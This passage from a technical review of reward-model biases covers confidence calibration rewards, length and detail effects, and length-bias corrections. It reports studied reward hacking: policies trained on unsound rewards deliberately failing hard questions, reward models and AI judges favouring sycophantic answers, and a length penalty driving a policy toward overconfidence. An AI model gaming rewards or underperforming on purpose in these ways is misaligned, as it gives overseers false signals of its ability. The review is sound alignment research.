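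The three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested strongly penalized hedging in actual text, although the hedging direction in *reward-lens* had raised a Skywork model's score.

### Low, medium and high confidence

In a separate test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to an answer. They avoided the scale from 0 to 10 because some reward models favored particular numbers regardless of what the numbers meant. This bias may also have affected the earlier experiment, although using several numbers in each range reduces the risk.

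For each question, the researchers recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first and which of the three confidence labels it scored highest on that answer. A well-calibrated model would favor "high" when it ranks the correct answer first and a lower label when it doesn't. The better models did this to some extent. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.35 for the Skywork model based on Llama, 0.27 for the Allen AI model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two models based on Qwen, and zero for DeBERTa.

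Because the scale had a middle level, this experiment could have shown whether reward peaks at "medium". But the published result is a correlation, which doesn't show how often the model chose "medium". The correlation would be perfect if the model chose "high" for every answer it knew and "medium" for the rest, or "medium" for every answer it knew and "low" for the rest.

The researchers again removed the relevant directions from the models' internal states, this time at several strengths. A strength of 1 removes a direction completely, and 1.5 subtracts more than was there.

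| Reward model | No removal | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Increasing the strength of the correction can reverse its effect. Full removal doubled the correlation for the Qwen-based model but cut it by more than half for the other two. A likely reason is that the removed directions carry both the bias toward "high" and some information about whether the answer is correct.

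### When a wrong answer pays better

Developers who can check answers can score confidence directly with a scoring rule, so they don't need a learned reward for it. But the quadratic rule has a serious flaw for this purpose. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns at most 0.79 in expectation, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always earns 1. The rule was made for forecasters, who can't affect the outcomes they predict, whereas a language model can produce a wrong answer on purpose.

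Damani and colleagues solve this by adding a point for correctness:

reward = y − (c − y)²

For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is then highest when the stated confidence is p, where it equals p². This maximum rises with p, so the policy should give the answer most likely to be correct and state its confidence honestly. On HotpotQA, this reward reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% when only correctness was rewarded. On six other datasets, calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone and 0.40 for the untrained model.

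Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage both accuracy and honest confidence. They consider any reward that pays f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c)

A sound reward must meet three conditions. Greater confidence must raise the reward for correct answers and lower it for wrong ones. The expected reward must be highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. This maximum must also increase with p, so that the policy always gains by giving an answer that is more likely to be correct.

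The second condition requires the slope of the expected reward to be zero at c = p, so p·f′(p) = −(1 − p)·g′(p). The peak expected reward then changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). The third condition therefore means that a correct answer must never receive less reward than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. Since f rises and g falls with confidence, this only needs to be checked at the lowest confidence. The quadratic rule alone fails because at zero confidence it gives a wrong answer one point more than a correct one. Adding one point for correctness makes the two rewards equal, which just meets the condition.

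If the penalty for poor calibration is larger, one point is no longer enough to make up the difference. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt, leaving out the constant 1 from the opening formula. Under all four rewards, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

| Reward | 20% chance of being correct | 40% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
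| Correctness plus quadratic rule | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Correctness plus twice the quadratic rule | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.28 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic rule | −0.30 | −0.27 | 0.09 |

The logarithmic rule gives a reward of log(c) for a correct answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The rule is proper, but its penalty has no limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can offset it at every confidence. With a one-point bonus, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than failing on purpose only if the chance of being correct is above about 65%. With the doubled quadratic rule, the threshold is 50%. Both rewards therefore give the policy a reason to fail hard questions on purpose and try only the easy ones.

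Tan and colleagues found this behavior in a model with 3 billion parameters. When used alone, the quadratic and logarithmic rules reduced its accuracy almost to zero on every dataset. On a version of HotpotQA with some source documents removed, a reward for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63% on easy questions and 21% on hard ones, while the doubled quadratic rule gave 53% and 10%. Some models trained on unsound rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

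The formulas don't fully predict when a policy will learn to fail deliberately. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, the doubled quadratic rule reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on the easy questions. On BigMath, accuracy on hard questions was still 32% under the same rule, although at that accuracy the policy could have increased its reward by giving up. An unsound reward makes deliberate failure score higher, but a policy has to try that strategy by chance during training before it can learn it.

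### From a sound formula to a trained model

Two rewards can both have their highest expected value when stated confidence matches the chance of being correct, and still train different behavior, because the expected reward can fall at different rates above and below that point. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, overstating or understating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. One of Tan and colleagues' alternatives gives c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, overstating confidence by 0.2 then lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while understating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.05.

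A perfect optimizer would reach the peak in either case, but real training often stops before reaching it. Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by how heavily they penalize overconfidence. Models trained with heavier penalties were generally less overconfident, except for one that often failed to follow the required answer format.

Another way to reward honest confidence is to let the policy abstain. The user sets a threshold t, and the policy receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for giving it is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is better than abstaining only if p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

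Stating a confidence of 0.7 amounts to answering at every confidence threshold below 0.7 and abstaining at every one above it. Multiplying the abstention reward at each threshold t by 2(1 − t) and adding up the results over all thresholds from 0 to the stated confidence gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every sound reward is a weighted sum of this kind, plus a constant for correct answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers.

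An earlier attempt to train one model for all thresholds failed because the model behaved the same way whatever threshold the user set. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this to the training algorithm. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are abstentions and half are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, their rewards are 0 and −1, and at 0.9 they are 0 and −9. After the division, both pairs become +1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards, and most groups contained only one or two.

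He and colleagues removed the division and, to keep training stable, gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. At the highest threshold, this accuracy is 9 points below the 90% the user asked for, so the model answered some questions on which abstaining had the higher expected reward.

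## Detail and reward

Detail is harder to measure than length in tokens or a stated confidence such as 70%, because an answer can become more detailed in several ways. A writer could make a claim more specific by changing "The Brooklyn Bridge is old" to "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in May 1883". The writer could also add a second claim, such as that it was then the world's longest suspension bridge, or explain why the city wanted a bridge. A new claim or an explanation adds words, and a more specific claim often does too.

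When a language model is told to write "in more detail", its answers usually differ in length as well as detail, so a curve drawn from their scores combines the two effects.

### Measurable doses of detail

Researchers can avoid this by choosing one kind of detail and holding the rest fixed.

| Dose | How to count it | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | Split the answer into separate statements and count those that a reliable source confirms | Length, specificity |
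| Specificity | Count the supported claims that give a name, date, number or other particular | Length, number of claims |
| Explanation | Count the reasons and examples given for each main claim | Length, number of main claims |

When length is fixed, adding detail to a response means removing something else. Replacing filler with claims gives the reader more information for the same effort, while replacing explanation with claims makes the response broader but less deep. These are different experiments, and reward could rise in one and fall in the other.

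Unsupported claims need a separate count. Otherwise ten invented dates would count as more detail than five real ones.

An invented example shows how much the choice of dose matters. Suppose an answer with c supported claims and L tokens earns a reward of 4√c − 0.01L, and each claim takes 50 tokens to state.

| Claims | Tokens at 50 per claim | Reward when claims add length | Reward at a fixed 1,800 tokens | Reward for 4 claims padded to the length in column 2 |
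|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 6 | −10 | 6 |
| 9 | 450 | 7.5 | −6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 800 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 7.5 | 2 | −4.5 |
| 36 | 1,800 | 6 | 6 | −10 |

The same reward peaks at 16 claims if each claim adds length, rises throughout if length is fixed, and falls throughout if only the padding grows. The three curves are related by

change per added claim = effect of a claim at fixed length + tokens per claim × effect of a token at fixed claims

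In the example this is 2/√c − 0.5, which is zero at 16 claims, where reward peaks. A model that needed only 25 tokens per claim would reach the peak at 64 claims. The level of detail at which reward peaks therefore depends partly on how concisely the model writes.

### Vague and specific answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares vague and specific answers, which is the closest thing to a test of detail at fixed length. The study covers five attributes: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions, following the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues. Four open reward models scored the versions with and without the attribute. Three people also judged which answer in each pair was better, and the majority decided.

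| Attribute | People preferring the version with more of it | Reward models preferring it | Pairs on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% | 26% to 44% |
| Structure | About 90% | 90% | 13% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Less often than people | 41% |
| Vagueness | About 30% or less | 61% | Over 50% |

The disagreement range for length and people's preference for vagueness are estimates based on the paper's other figures and its averages over the five attributes. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed most from people on length and vagueness. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

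The rewriting instructions suggest that the vagueness result reflects a preference for breadth over depth, rather than a general dislike of detail. GPT-4o had to touch briefly on a wider range of aspects in the vague version, and pick the most relevant aspect and go deeper in the specific version, at roughly the same length. Whether reward models appear to like or dislike detail therefore depends on whether a researcher measures it by counting points or specifics.

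Formatting may explain part of the preference for vague answers. These reward models strongly favored structured answers, and in the pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of labeled points while the specific one is prose.

The researchers judged vagueness themselves, and crowdworkers judged the other four attributes. Vagueness needed expert judges because the questions were about research on language processing. Experts may want depth where newcomers want an overview, so the gap between human and reward model preferences could be smaller for other readers.

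People's preference for jargon in existing answers can differ from their preference when jargon is added by editing. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54% of the time. When GPT-4o added jargon to an existing answer, people chose the edited version only 21% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may accompany expertise, which rewriting doesn't add.

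Each attribute has only two levels in this study, so the experiment couldn't detect whether an answer that covers three aspects in moderate depth would score higher than both the broad version and the deep one.

### Length as a sign of information

People in that study disliked longer answers when the instruction was to change only the length, but they may still like longer answers that contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* builds on this distinction by separating the amount of information in an answer from qualities that don't depend on length, which the researchers call desirability. They estimate the amount of information with an entropy formula that depends on how varied the text is, not on whether it is true.

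They tested each part on AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. To vary desirability, they asked for answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated details, with about the same entropy as ordinary answers. These lost to ordinary answers most of the time. An ordinary answer pasted three times in a row, which adds length but no information, also lost most of the time. This is good evidence that the judge doesn't reward length by itself.

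To vary the amount of information, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers. With an AI judge, concise answers won 16% of comparisons with ordinary ones, and detailed answers won 66%. Human judges gave similar results, 11% and 62%, so the preference for detailed answers isn't peculiar to the AI judge.

The detailed answers were also longer. When the researchers compared them with answers from the same 200-word length range, their win rate fell to 55% with the AI judge and 56% with people. Length may explain part of the remaining advantage, because answers in the same range can still differ by more than 100 words.

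Ten reward models also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. For nine of them, the average score rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed. Reward could be saturating as detail increases, but the spacing between the levels is unknown, as in the AlpacaEval test of length instructions.

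In the most informative experiment, GPT-4 answered every instruction five times, each time within a different word range, and the judge compared each answer with an ordinary one. The ordinary answers averaged 364 words. The last two columns below, calculated from the published averages, show how much the win rate changed from the row above.

| Average words | Entropy | Win rate | Change per 100 words | Change per 10 units of entropy |
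|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 20.7% | – | – |
| 355 | 414 | 47.3% | +12.7 | +5.2 |
| 541 | 435 | 62.6% | +8.2 | +7.5 |
| 708 | 447 | 71.2% | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 913 | 456 | 67.0% | −2.1 | −4.8 |

The win rate flattens steadily over the first four levels when plotted against words, but rises at a fairly constant rate when plotted against entropy. This supports the earlier suggestion that reward plateaus with length because later words add less information.

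At the fifth level, the win rate fell even though entropy still rose. The researchers attribute this to lower desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent. But they define desirability as the chance that the judge accepts an answer, so almost any fall that entropy can't explain would count as a loss of desirability. Measuring consistency or repetition separately would make the explanation testable.

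The fall itself is also uncertain. If each comparison were an independent win or loss, the 4.2-point difference would be about 1.8 standard errors. Checking whether the reversal is real would require the scores for individual instructions or a second set of answers.

### Varying length and content separately

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) built pairs that vary one factor at a time. They started from 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, and used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 altered versions.

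In half of these, the content stays the same and the length changes, through methods such as adding filler sentences, repetition or summarizing. In the other half, the content changes and the length stays about the same. One method removes details. In an answer about a musician, it replaced the album title *The Stranger* with "a different project" and "the 1970s" with "the late 20th century". Another elaborates, for example by replacing "Studying improves cognitive skills" with "Reading books enhances memory and focus". A third substitutes false facts, such as "fifth studio album" for "fourth".

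The detail-removal pairs come close to measuring the effect of specificity at fixed length, and the substitutions would show whether a reward model rewards false specifics. A reward model that scored true and false specifics equally would encourage a policy to invent them.

Kim and colleagues used the pairs to check how often changing only an answer's length reversed a reward model's choice between two answers. They labeled a pair as length-biased if more than half of its altered versions reversed the choice, and 47% of the pairs met this threshold. The figure doesn't describe preference data in general, because the sample contained only pairs in which the longer answer had won. It may also include reversals caused by unstable scores, since a model that chose at random would often reverse its choices too.

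They controlled length only loosely. They sorted answers into five ranges and treated all answers within a range as equally long, but the middle range runs from 98 to 204 tokens and the top one from 377 to 5,220. With five ranges, they could have used the content-fixed versions to plot reward against length with content held constant, but they published counts of reversals instead.

They then retrained reward models on the altered pairs. With one set of training examples, they taught the model to prefer each original answer to its altered version of the same length, assuming that the alteration made the content worse. That assumption is reasonable for deleted details and false facts, but if the elaborated versions are also labeled as worse, the model learns to penalize added specifics.

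A policy trained on the retrained reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than a policy trained on the original and won 33% of comparisons with a stronger model, up from 28%. But the retrained reward model chose the better answer in only 51% of RewardBench pairs, close to chance, so it's unclear how well it had learned to judge content.

No published experiment seems to have varied detail over three or more levels while holding length fixed. The five word-count ranges above come closest, but information increases with length across them.

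Such an experiment would require few resources. For each question, researchers could write 200-token answers that contain 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 claims from a checked list of 12. One series would fill the remaining space with explanation and another with filler. Repeating both series at 400 tokens would show how reward depends separately on the number of claims and on length, which is enough to predict the reward curve for a policy that adds both claims and length.

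### Readers who want different amounts

Even a well-designed experiment could produce a flat curve if readers disagree about how much detail is right. Suppose equal numbers of readers want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 facts, and a reader who wants m facts gives a reward of 10 × exp(−(x − m)²/8) to an answer with x facts.

| Facts | Reader who wants 4 | Reader who wants 8 | Average over all readers |
|---|---|---|---|
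| 2 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 3.5 |

Between 4 and 8 facts, the average reward changes by only 0.3 points, while the two readers' own rewards change by 8.6. Detail therefore seems to hardly matter in this range if you look only at the average. A policy that always gave 6 facts would earn 5.0, while one that gave each reader their preferred number of facts would earn 10.

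The flattening depends on the shape of the individual curves. The parabolas used in earlier examples keep getting steeper away from their peaks, and averaging them lowers the peak but leaves the curve just as sharply bent. The bell-shaped curves here level off, so a reader who already finds an answer far too long likes it only slightly less if it gets longer.

Preference labels also hide the disagreement. If every reader picks the answer they like better, an answer with 6 facts beats one with 4 facts 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices learns a gap of only 0.4 points between those two answers, and no gap between answers with 4 facts and 8 facts.

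Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that real readers do differ in this way. They analyzed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people from many countries first stated how much they valued seven attributes of AI answers, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. By comparing answers to the same prompt, they estimated how much ratings changed with each feature of the text when the other features were held constant.

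An answer one standard deviation longer than usual for its prompt received 5.6 more points. This effect varied between people, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If it follows a normal distribution, about 10% of people rate longer answers lower.

The nearest measure of detail was the number of figures and capitalized words per 100 words, a rough count of specifics. Its average weight was close to zero (−0.5 points), but the standard deviation between people was 2.4 points. By the same calculation, about 42% of people reward this kind of detail and 58% penalize it. The evidence for these differences is weaker than for length, and a second, less precise method couldn't confirm the spread for either feature. The count is also a poor measure of what readers see as detail, because it was almost unrelated to how factual and informative they found an answer. Readers did find longer answers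 more informative.

People's stated priorities predicted these weights poorly. Those who gave "factual and informative" answers a higher priority didn't reward length more. Direct requests were a better predictor. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. These figures are minimums because they come from a keyword search that missed most such requests.

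The estimates assume that each person's rating changes linearly with the logarithm of length, so they show whether someone prefers longer or shorter answers but not what length they would like best. The answers were short, with a median of 57 words, and a length cap cut off about 13% of them mid-sentence. Many readers who wanted longer answers than these might still find 500 words too long.

Finding each reader's preferred amount of detail would take far more data. The typical participant had six conversations, and weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02. Adding personal information to a model that predicted which answer people would rate higher raised its accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. Chen and colleagues gained 1.11 points by improving the model that treats everyone alike.

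## Length penalties and other corrections

Developers who find that a reward model favors long answers usually try to correct its scores. The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every token. This cancels the bias only if each extra token raises the reward by the same amount, but the curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted flattened beyond about 100 tokens.

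Suppose reward rises by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and then stays level. The table shows the reward that remains after penalties of three sizes.

| Tokens | Original reward | 0.0026 per token | 0.004 per token | 0.01 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.22 | −0.2 | −2 |

With a penalty of 0.004 per token, reward peaks at 100 tokens and then falls instead of leveling off, and an answer of 300 tokens scores lower than an empty one. The largest penalty removes the rise below 100 tokens but makes reward fall steeply above it. No fixed per-token penalty can flatten the whole curve, because reward doesn't rise linearly with length.

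Measuring the correlation between length and reward, a common check for length bias, would miss the problem. If answer lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 300 tokens, the penalty of 0.0026 per token brings this correlation to zero. But the corrected reward still rises by 0.74 up to about 100 tokens and then falls by 0.52, so training on it would push a policy toward answers of about 100 tokens for every question.

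### Corrections that assume a straight line

The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the scale of the reward scores, which is arbitrary. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of several reward models and used the results to rank 184 language models. They compared each ranking with AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking. The penalty lowered the rank correlation from 0.89 to 0.72 for one reward model, internlm2-7b-reward, but barely changed it for another, Eurus-RM-7b. Huang and colleagues attribute this to differences in reward scale, which can make the same penalty too large for one model and negligible for another.

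ODIN, a method that Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't require developers to choose a penalty. It gives the reward model two outputs computed from the same internal state. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length output and use the other, which should measure quality. But this correlation captures only straight-line relationships, so the quality output could still rise and then fall with length, as the reward does after the 0.0026 penalty.

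### Corrections that follow the curve

Huang and colleagues propose to estimate the curve from scored answers and subtract it. For two answers A and B, the corrected difference in reward is

r(A) − r(B) − (m(A) − m(B))

Here m is the average reward of answers with about the same length. They estimate it with local regression. At each length, this method fits a straight line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight, and takes the line's value at that length. Repeating this at every length traces a curve. The method assumes a linear relationship only among answers of similar length, although Zhao and colleagues group it with methods that assume linearity. In the plateau example, it would recover the bend and leave a reward of zero at every length.

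The method requires no training and works with a few hundred scored answers. The best variant raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. On that benchmark, the rank correlation between length and reward averaged 0.29 in absolute value before correction, 0.21 with the fixed penalty and 0.02 with local regression.

The fixed penalty did better when Huang and colleagues used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. Across four combinations of a language model and a reward model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval averaged 52.2% with the original scores, 58.0% with the fixed penalty and 60.5% with local regression. The fixed penalty produced about 70% of the improvement that local regression did, even though a straight line fits the curve poorly.

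Local regression makes the strong assumption that average true reward is the same at every length, so it also removes any increase in reward that longer answers deserve. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only a fraction of the fitted curve, but someone has to decide how much of the curve is bias.

Like the fitted curve, this correction pools answers to different prompts. If reward rises by 0.003 per token in the pooled data but by only 0.001 among answers to the same prompt, subtracting the pooled trend leaves reward falling by 0.002 per token on every prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar effect after applying local regression to five reward models. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four newer reward models ended up with a negative correlation,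 and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. With one of the reward models, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points.

### The fitted curve compared with a penalty and ODIN

Zhao and colleagues use their fitted curve to retrain the reward model instead of subtracting the curve from its scores. Training alternates between the reward model and the small network that fits the curve, switching every eight steps. The reward model trains on the preference pairs, with an added loss equal to the size of the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The small network can then fit any bend that remains in the reward when it next trains.

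They compared this method with a length penalty and ODIN. The table shows results for reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns describe answers chosen by best-of-n sampling with n = 8. The win rate is against the starting model's ordinary answers, with GPT-4 as the judge and AlpacaEval's length adjustment.

| Correction | Accuracy, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Win rate | Average tokens |
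|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

The fitted curve hardly changed overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by 8.8 points on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and lowered it by 7.1 points on pairs where they preferred the longer one. Both changes were larger for Gemma2-9B, at 18.8 and 11.8 points.

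Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy doesn't reflect a loss of ability, because a model that always chose the longer answer would be right on every pair where people preferred the longer one. Their argument is fair, and the higher win rates support it. But some of those longer answers were presumably better because they contained more, and the accuracy figures don't show how many of them the corrected model now misjudges.

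The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of fitting a curve, because the experiments don't include the same alternating training with a straight line. The corrections also differ in strength. The penalty shortened the selected answers by only four tokens, so a larger one might have done better. Brevity can't fully explain the fitted curve's advantage, since ODIN's answers were shorter than those chosen with the curve and won less often. Zhao and colleagues did not test local regression, which can fit the same curve without retraining.

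### A different correction for each prompt

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object to applying any single correction to every prompt. A request to "explain like I'm five" may call for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy may not. Their reward model has a quality output and a length output, much like ODIN's, plus a third output that reads only the prompt and sets a weight:

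reward = quality + weight(prompt) × length reward

They trained it on the WebGPT comparisons and tested it against ODIN and a reward model trained on length-balanced data. They divided the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
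| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

ODIN and the balanced data both lowered overall accuracy because they more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs. The prompt-dependent weight avoided most of this loss. However, Bu and colleagues grouped the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so a "length-sensitive" pair need not come from a question that calls for a long answer.

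Policies trained on these reward models wrote answers averaging 261 tokens with no correction, 206 with ODIN and 228 with the prompt-dependent weight. When GPT-4o compared the policy trained with the prompt-dependent weight to the uncorrected one, it preferred the prompt-dependent policy in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy in 28%. The published shares for each group are all multiples of 2%, which would fit about 50 questions per group. That would be too few to establish a 9-point lead.

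Giving each prompt its own weight keeps opposite slopes from canceling out in an average. But training pushes the length output toward a straight-line relationship with the number of tokens, so each prompt gets roughly one slope. The model can learn that explanations should be longer, but not that they should stop at 400 tokens.

### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state, with no need for an explicit curve over length. They averaged the final internal states for verbose correct answers to math problems, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and scaled the difference to length one. If h is the state for some answer, p is this direction, and the reward is a weighted sum of h with weights w, removing the direction gives

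corrected reward = w·h − (p·h)(w·p)

The correction is linear in p·h, the model's internal measure of verbosity, but p·h doesn't have to be linear in the number of tokens. If p·h levels off at 100 tokens, the correction does too. The method can therefore remove a bend in the relationship between reward and length, provided that p·h bends in the same way.

Removing the direction can also correct a bias for or against longer answers. For DeBERTa, which favored length, it lowered the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. For the Skywork model based on Llama, which had penalized verbose math answers, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

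With best-of-n sampling at 64 answers per prompt, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five models. Fein and colleagues found a new direction from AlpacaEval prompts for this test instead of reusing the one from math, so the result isn't evidence that one direction works everywhere. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

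The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction that represents agreement with the user. Whenever removing it lowered the reward for agreeing with users' wrong answers, it also lowered the reward for agreeing with right ones or caused other losses.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

All of these methods try to change how one attribute affects the score, but a policy trained on the corrected score may also change in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a test of this, in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 600 steps. The reward was the score from the Llama-based Skywork model minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each penalty level, each with a different random seed.

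| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that models answer in their own words, the policies with the penalty were less accurate, stated more confidence, and were worse at giving higher confidence to their correct answers. Accuracy didn't change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty worked.

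The policies trained without a penalty kept the original model's confidence and TriviaQA accuracy. This is good evidence that the penalty, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the damage. How it did so is less certain. The researchers argue that the penalty blocked one way of gaining reward, so optimization shifted toward confident language, which reward models also favor.

The length penalty could also contribute more directly, because expressions of doubt make answers longer. A seven-word hedge is about nine tokens, so the strongest penalty subtracts 0.7 points for including one. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact before stating it, which could lower accuracy on TriviaQA even if confidence played no part. Repeating the experiment with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would help separate these explanations.

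This Skywork reward model already penalized verbose math answers, so there may have been little length bias to correct. A well-measured correction might not affect a small policy the way this penalty did.

### Why a fixed test set can't confirm a correction

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, such as RewardBench. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated from such a collection can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one.

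The proof uses an example in which each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, all measured in standard deviations from the average. The proxy reward is the sum of all three, and the true reward is quality alone. The correction removes length from the proxy.

Suppose the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution. With a KL weight of 1, rewarding length raises the average length by one standard deviation. It also changes average confidence and quality, by amounts equal to their correlations with length in the starting model's answers. For instance, if longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length also raises quality. Removing the reward for length undoes these changes. The table gives the results for four starting models.

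| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same uncorrected reward model, the same corrected one and the same test set. Every score based on the test set is therefore the same, including accuracy, the correlation between reward and length, and even a direct comparison with the true reward. The outcomes differ only because of the starting models, which the test set contains no information about.

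The table also shows a weakness in the definitions, which count any change in another unwanted attribute as a shifted bias, even a decrease. In the second and third rows, confidence falls, which would be welcome in an overconfident model. Confidence would rise, as it did in the training experiment, only if the starting model's shorter answers were more confident than its longer ones.

The theorem shows that misleading cases exist, not that they are common. It also relies on the test answers coming from a different distribution than the starting model's. If the test answers are sampled from the starting model and the KL weight is known, a researcher can estimate what the optimized policy would do by giving more weight to high-scoring answers. The researchers note that this estimate becomes unreliable when the policy moves toward answers the starting model rarely writes.

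### Testing the optimized policy

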